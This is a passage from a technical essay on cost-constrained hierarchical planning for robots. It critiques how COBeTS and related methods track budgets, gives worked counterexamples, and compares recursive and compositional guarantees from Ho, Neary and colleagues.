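A program can also allocate too much budget through cost tracking that seems careful. The following example is a constructed calculation, not a published result. The limit is 1, costs are undiscounted, and one option costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1. The program allows a call to the option if the expected cost fits within the remaining budget. It then deducts the actual cost and sets the budget to zero if the result is negative.

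The first call uses a budget of 1 and has an expected cost of 1. If it costs 2, the budget falls to zero and the robot may make no more such calls. If it costs nothing, the budget is still 1 and the program allows another call. With at most two calls, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With at most n calls it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1) = 2 − 1/2^(n−1)

which approaches 2. With no maximum, the robot keeps calling the option until it has incurred a cost of 2, so the total is 2 with probability 1. Every call met its budget, but the budgets themselves have an expected sum that approaches 2, twice the limit.

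Setting negative budgets to zero hides the error but does not cause it. If the program recorded a budget of −1 after an unlucky call, it would still allow the same calls. After the first call, the remaining budget is 1 or −1, which correctly averages zero. But the robot uses the remaining 1 in the lucky half of its runs, and it cannot offset the excess of 1 in the unlucky half because costs cannot be negative.

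Rare, high costs make the excess larger. An option that costs 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing, also has an expected cost of 1. Ten permitted calls bring the expected total to (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / 0.01 = 9.6, and unlimited calls bring it to 100. A run's total can still exceed the limit by no more than the difference between the highest possible cost of the last call that costs anything and that call's expected cost, because the call starts with at least its expected cost left in the budget. For the option that costs 0 or 2, that difference is 1.

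Either of two changes corrects the accounting. The program can deduct each call's expected cost instead of its actual cost. With a limit of 1, the budget is then zero after one call in every run, and the expected total is 1. Alternatively, the program can keep deducting actual costs but allow a call only if its highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. With a limit of 1, this rules out the option. The table compares the original rule with these two for a limit of 5, when the robot calls the option as often as each rule allows.

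| Deducted after a call | Must fit the budget before a call | Average number of calls | Expected total cost | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | Expected cost | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected cost | Expected cost | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Actual cost | Highest possible cost | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Deducting expected cost uses the whole limit but allows single runs that cost twice the limit. Testing against the highest possible cost keeps every run within the limit but gives up one call in five on average. Only the mixed rule in the top row breaks the limit on expected cost.

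### COBeTS and locally feasible options

According to Proposition 3 of Jamgochian and colleagues, COBeTS stays within the cost limit if all its options are locally feasible. Whether this is true depends on whether an option's budget must cover all cost to the end of the episode, as in their formula, or only the cost "while it is in control", as in their informal explanation.

With the formula, the proposition is true but circular. At the first decision the robot has incurred no cost, so the budget is d, and Q_C for the option that COBeTS chooses is the expected cost of the whole episode. Local feasibility at that decision is therefore the original constraint, and the same condition at later decisions is not needed for the conclusion.

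This version also does not let a designer certify options in advance, because whether the corridor option satisfies it depends on what the robot does after the corridor, which the manager chooses. COBeTS can estimate Q_C during its search, but safety then depends on the accuracy of the search, whereas feasible options were meant to keep the robot safe even when the search is short.

The informal explanation would let a designer check each option separately, but the proposition is false. The counterexample has to be changed to use randomness in what the robot observes. COBeTS deducts expected cost at each step, so a coin toss within a single step cannot restore the budget, but chance can still affect the budget through those observations.

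Suppose a robot has an option that takes two steps, with γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 1. In the first step the robot looks at the floor, at no cost. In the second it crosses the floor, which costs 2 if wet and nothing if dry. Wet and dry are equally likely, and each call crosses a different stretch of floor. The option's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.99, which is within the budget of 1. If the floor is dry, COBeTS deducts nothing, and dividing by γ twice raises the budget to 1.02, so the robot may call the option again. If the floor is wet, the deduction takes the budget below zero. COBeTS then sets it to zero, and from then on the robot chooses an option that waits at no cost.

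With at most two crossings, the expected discounted cost is 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² × 0.99 = 1.48. With no maximum number of crossings, it is 0.99 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.99²) = 1.94. This is almost twice the limit, even though every option kept its expected cost within a non-negative budget during its own run.

The proof of Proposition 3 has a gap here. It relies on Proposition 2, which requires the budget to equal (d − C_past) / γ^(tₑ). But the execution procedure that Jamgochian and colleagues give sets the budget to zero whenever this quantity is negative. After a wet crossing, waiting at no cost is feasible for a budget of zero, but the past cost alone exceeds the limit, so the option is not one-step globally feasible.

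The informal explanation also uses the word "guaranteed". If that means an option stays within its budget whatever the robot observes along the way, the proposition holds, because the budget never falls below zero and the deductions never total more than d. A designer could check such a bound separately for each option, but it would rule out the crossing. A less strict fix is to deduct the option's whole expected cost when the manager calls it. After the first crossing, the budget is then (1 − 0.99) / 0.99² ≈ 0.01 whether the floor was wet or dry, so the robot is not allowed to cross again.

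Jamgochian and colleagues presented COBeTS at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) write that a planner that uses options, evidently COBeTS, has "some sort of anytime satisfiability". They count its need for locally feasible options as a limitation but do not make clear which costs local feasibility covers.

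Their main criticism is that COBeTS and two earlier planners without options enforce the limit only from the root of the search tree, the robot's current situation. The robot will also enforce the limit from later situations when it replans, but the current search does not account for this, so it plans for future behavior that differs from what the robot will actually do. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) proposes a recursive form of dual ascent to counter this short-sightedness.

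Zhitnikov and Indelman also point to an error in the estimates. A search tree averages over everything the planner has tried, including dangerous actions that it will not end up taking. Their planner removes actions that break its safety condition, along with their contribution to the averages, so the tree always contains only safe actions. It limits a probability instead of an expected sum, because an expected sum allows a few very bad values if others make up for them. The guarantee covers the part of the tree that the planner has built so far.

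### Keeping the limit after every observation

Another way to stop luck from refilling a budget is to apply the limit again after everything the robot learns. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, require that after every possible history of actions and observations

(expected cost so far) + γ^t × (expected cost-to-go) ≤ d

They track the remaining budget with the same formula as COBeTS, but do not set negative values to zero. They also bound the whole cost-to-go, so their condition at time 0 is the original limit. The conditions at later times make the overall constraint stricter.

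Ho and colleagues illustrate a problem with the ordinary constraint on expected cost using a rover that chooses between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A has the higher reward and is rocky with probability 0.5, in which case driving through it costs 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover has a sensor that detects rocks correctly 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of driving through is 8. If it reports none, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, exactly the limit. The best policy under the ordinary constraint is therefore to ignore the sensor and drive into tunnel A even after a report of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

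The rover will not carry out this policy if it plans again after the sensor report. The limit is then 5 and tunnel A has an expected cost of 8, so the rover chooses tunnel B. In a simplified version of the problem, always choosing A earns 12 and starting with B earns 10. Starting with A and then planning again earns less than 10, so the rover would have done better to start with B. A manager that checks its remaining budget at every decision epoch can have the same problem if it made its first choice assuming that it would later ignore the budget.

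Under the stricter condition, replanning later gives the same plan. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets this condition, some deterministic policy is optimal. In the cave, the rover takes tunnel A only after a report of no rocks, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

That leaves four fifths of the limit unused, and policies for other problems lose reward in the same way. In the earlier choice between a fast and a slow option, the stricter condition forbids the fast one because its cost of 4 exceeds the limit of 1 once the robot takes it. The manager then earns 6 instead of 7.

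Ho and colleagues' condition is also stricter than Brahmanage and Kumar's update, which can raise the budget after an unlucky outcome as long as the average budget across outcomes stays within the limit. Ho and colleagues see their condition as a compromise between limiting the average cost and limiting the worst-case cost. They consider a worst-case limit too strict for robots that are never sure of their state.

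When the condition is applied to options, it still concerns the whole cost-to-go. It makes a manager consistent from one decision epoch to the next, but a designer cannot use it to check one option without knowing which others will follow.

### Composing success probabilities

Designers can check options separately when the requirement is a probability of success. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) train one subsystem for each part of a task. Each subsystem has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a policy. It succeeds if it reaches an exit state within the time limit. Otherwise, the run stops and the whole task fails. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) defines these subsystems as options.

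The manager plans in a simplified model in which subsystem c succeeds with a fixed probability p_c. Neary and colleagues prove that the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts if two conditions hold:

- From every one of its entry states, subsystem c succeeds with probability at least p_c.
- The subsystems fit together. If any exit state of one is an entry state of another, then all its exit states are.

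Because of the condition on exit states, the manager has the same choice of subsystems wherever the last one happened to stop.

The result is closely related to the composition theorem for costs. Let a failure cost 1 and everything else cost 0. Since a failure ends the run, the expected total cost is the probability that some subsystem fails. Each call has a budget of 1 − p_c. With five subsystems and p_c = 0.99 for each, the budgets total at most 0.05, so the probability of failure is at most 5%. Multiplying the success probabilities gives a slightly tighter bound, 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%, because a run that has already failed makes no further calls.

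None of the three counterexamples applies to this system. Repeated calls lower the predicted success, so 50 calls at 0.99 each give 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The bound has to hold from every entry state. Each p_c is fixed before the run starts, so a lucky run does not increase the allowance.

Neary and colleagues also used an optimiser to set the requirements. It finds the lowest values of p_c that still let the manager reach the required overall probability, and repeats this as the subsystems learn. They tested it in a labyrinth of rooms, some with lava, where each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. The system had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95. The optimiser started with the shortest route, which needed a success rate of 0.97 in the upper lava room. The subsystem for that room reached only 0.88 in the training time allowed, so the optimiser switched to a longer route through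 five other subsystems, each with a requirement of 0.99.

Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy that learned the whole labyrinth. Neary and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because their system knew the entry and exit states beforehand.

The tests of the subsystems were weaker than the theorem requires. Neary and colleagues ran 300 trials of each subsystem from randomly chosen entry states and used the overall success rate. Like the average cost of the loading bay option, this rate is an average over starting states, while the theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state. A subsystem that always succeeds from nine tenths of its entry states and succeeds 90% of the time from the rest has an average success rate of 0.99. If the previous subsystem always stops in one of the less reliable entry states, the success rate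 is actually 0.90. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, and in the experiments the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones.

Three hundred trials are also few for a required success rate of 0.99. Neary and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With this method, even 300 successes in 300 trials would establish a success rate of only 0.93 at 95% confidence, and five subsystems that each succeed at that rate would all succeed about 70% of the time. An exact calculation for a perfect record gives 0.99 per subsystem at the same confidence.

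Costs are harder to certify in this way because they have a size as well as a probability. If a run can cost anything from 0 to 3, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5,400 runs from each start state to give 95% confidence that an option's expected cost is at most 0.05 above its sample average. Lu and colleagues note the same difference between their planner and compositional methods, in which a task either succeeds or fails.

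*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses probabilities, describing options by where and when they end and combining these descriptions into those of longer sequences. A planner can then add up the probabilities of reaching the goal and of violating a constraint along a sequence, and discard options that cannot succeed from their starting state. Treating a useful sequence as a single option also shrinks the search tree, in one example from 3³⁰ leaves (about 200 trillion) to 4¹⁰ (about a million).

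A designer can turn a violation probability into a bound on expected cost if the cost per episode has a maximum. For example, if at most 2% of episodes contain a violation and no episode can cost more than 100, the expected cost is at most 2. This bound is close only if violations usually cost nearly 100. If a typical violation costs 3, the expected cost is about 0.06.

### How much of the limit safe bounds leave unused

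Bounds that are safe for every manager must allow for managers that nobody would deploy. Suppose an option takes 10 steps and, as in the loading bay, has an average cost of 1 and a cost of 10 from its worst starts. A bound that covers all starts and unlimited calls requires a limit of 10 × 10.5 = 105. A manager that calls the option three times in a row, from the same mixture of starts as in training, has an expected discounted cost of 1 + 0.904 + 0.818 = 2.7, so the safe limit is almost 40 times what this manager needs.

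Knowing how options follow one another reduces the gap. Let V_max(s) be the highest expected cost that any manager could incur from state s:

V_max(s) = max over o of { C(s, o) + E[ γ^τ V_max(s′) ] }

If V_max(s₀) is at most d, no choice of these options can break the limit. The equation covers only possible sequences. Suppose the robot can enter the corridor only at the near door, and getting back there takes 20 steps on dry floor. The worst manager then crosses the wet patch once every 40 steps, and its cost is 2.74 / (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) = 8.3. The duration rule would require a limit of 15.05, because it is based on a new run every 20 steps.

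Computing V_max takes about as much work as training a manager, with cost in place of reward, but the result applies to every later manager that uses the same options. The designer must recompute it whenever a worker changes or a new option is added. Errors in the option costs also accumulate. If each C(s, o) is too low by 0.05 and options last 10 steps, V_max may be too low by 0.05 × 10.5 ≈ 0.52.

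If even V_max(s₀) exceeds the limit, the designer can restrict the manager. Letting it enter the corridor at most once per episode lowers the highest cost to 2.74, provided the state records whether the robot has already been there. Evaluating V_C for one particular manager gives that manager's cost exactly, apart from estimation error, but the result covers only that manager, and further training can make it out of date.
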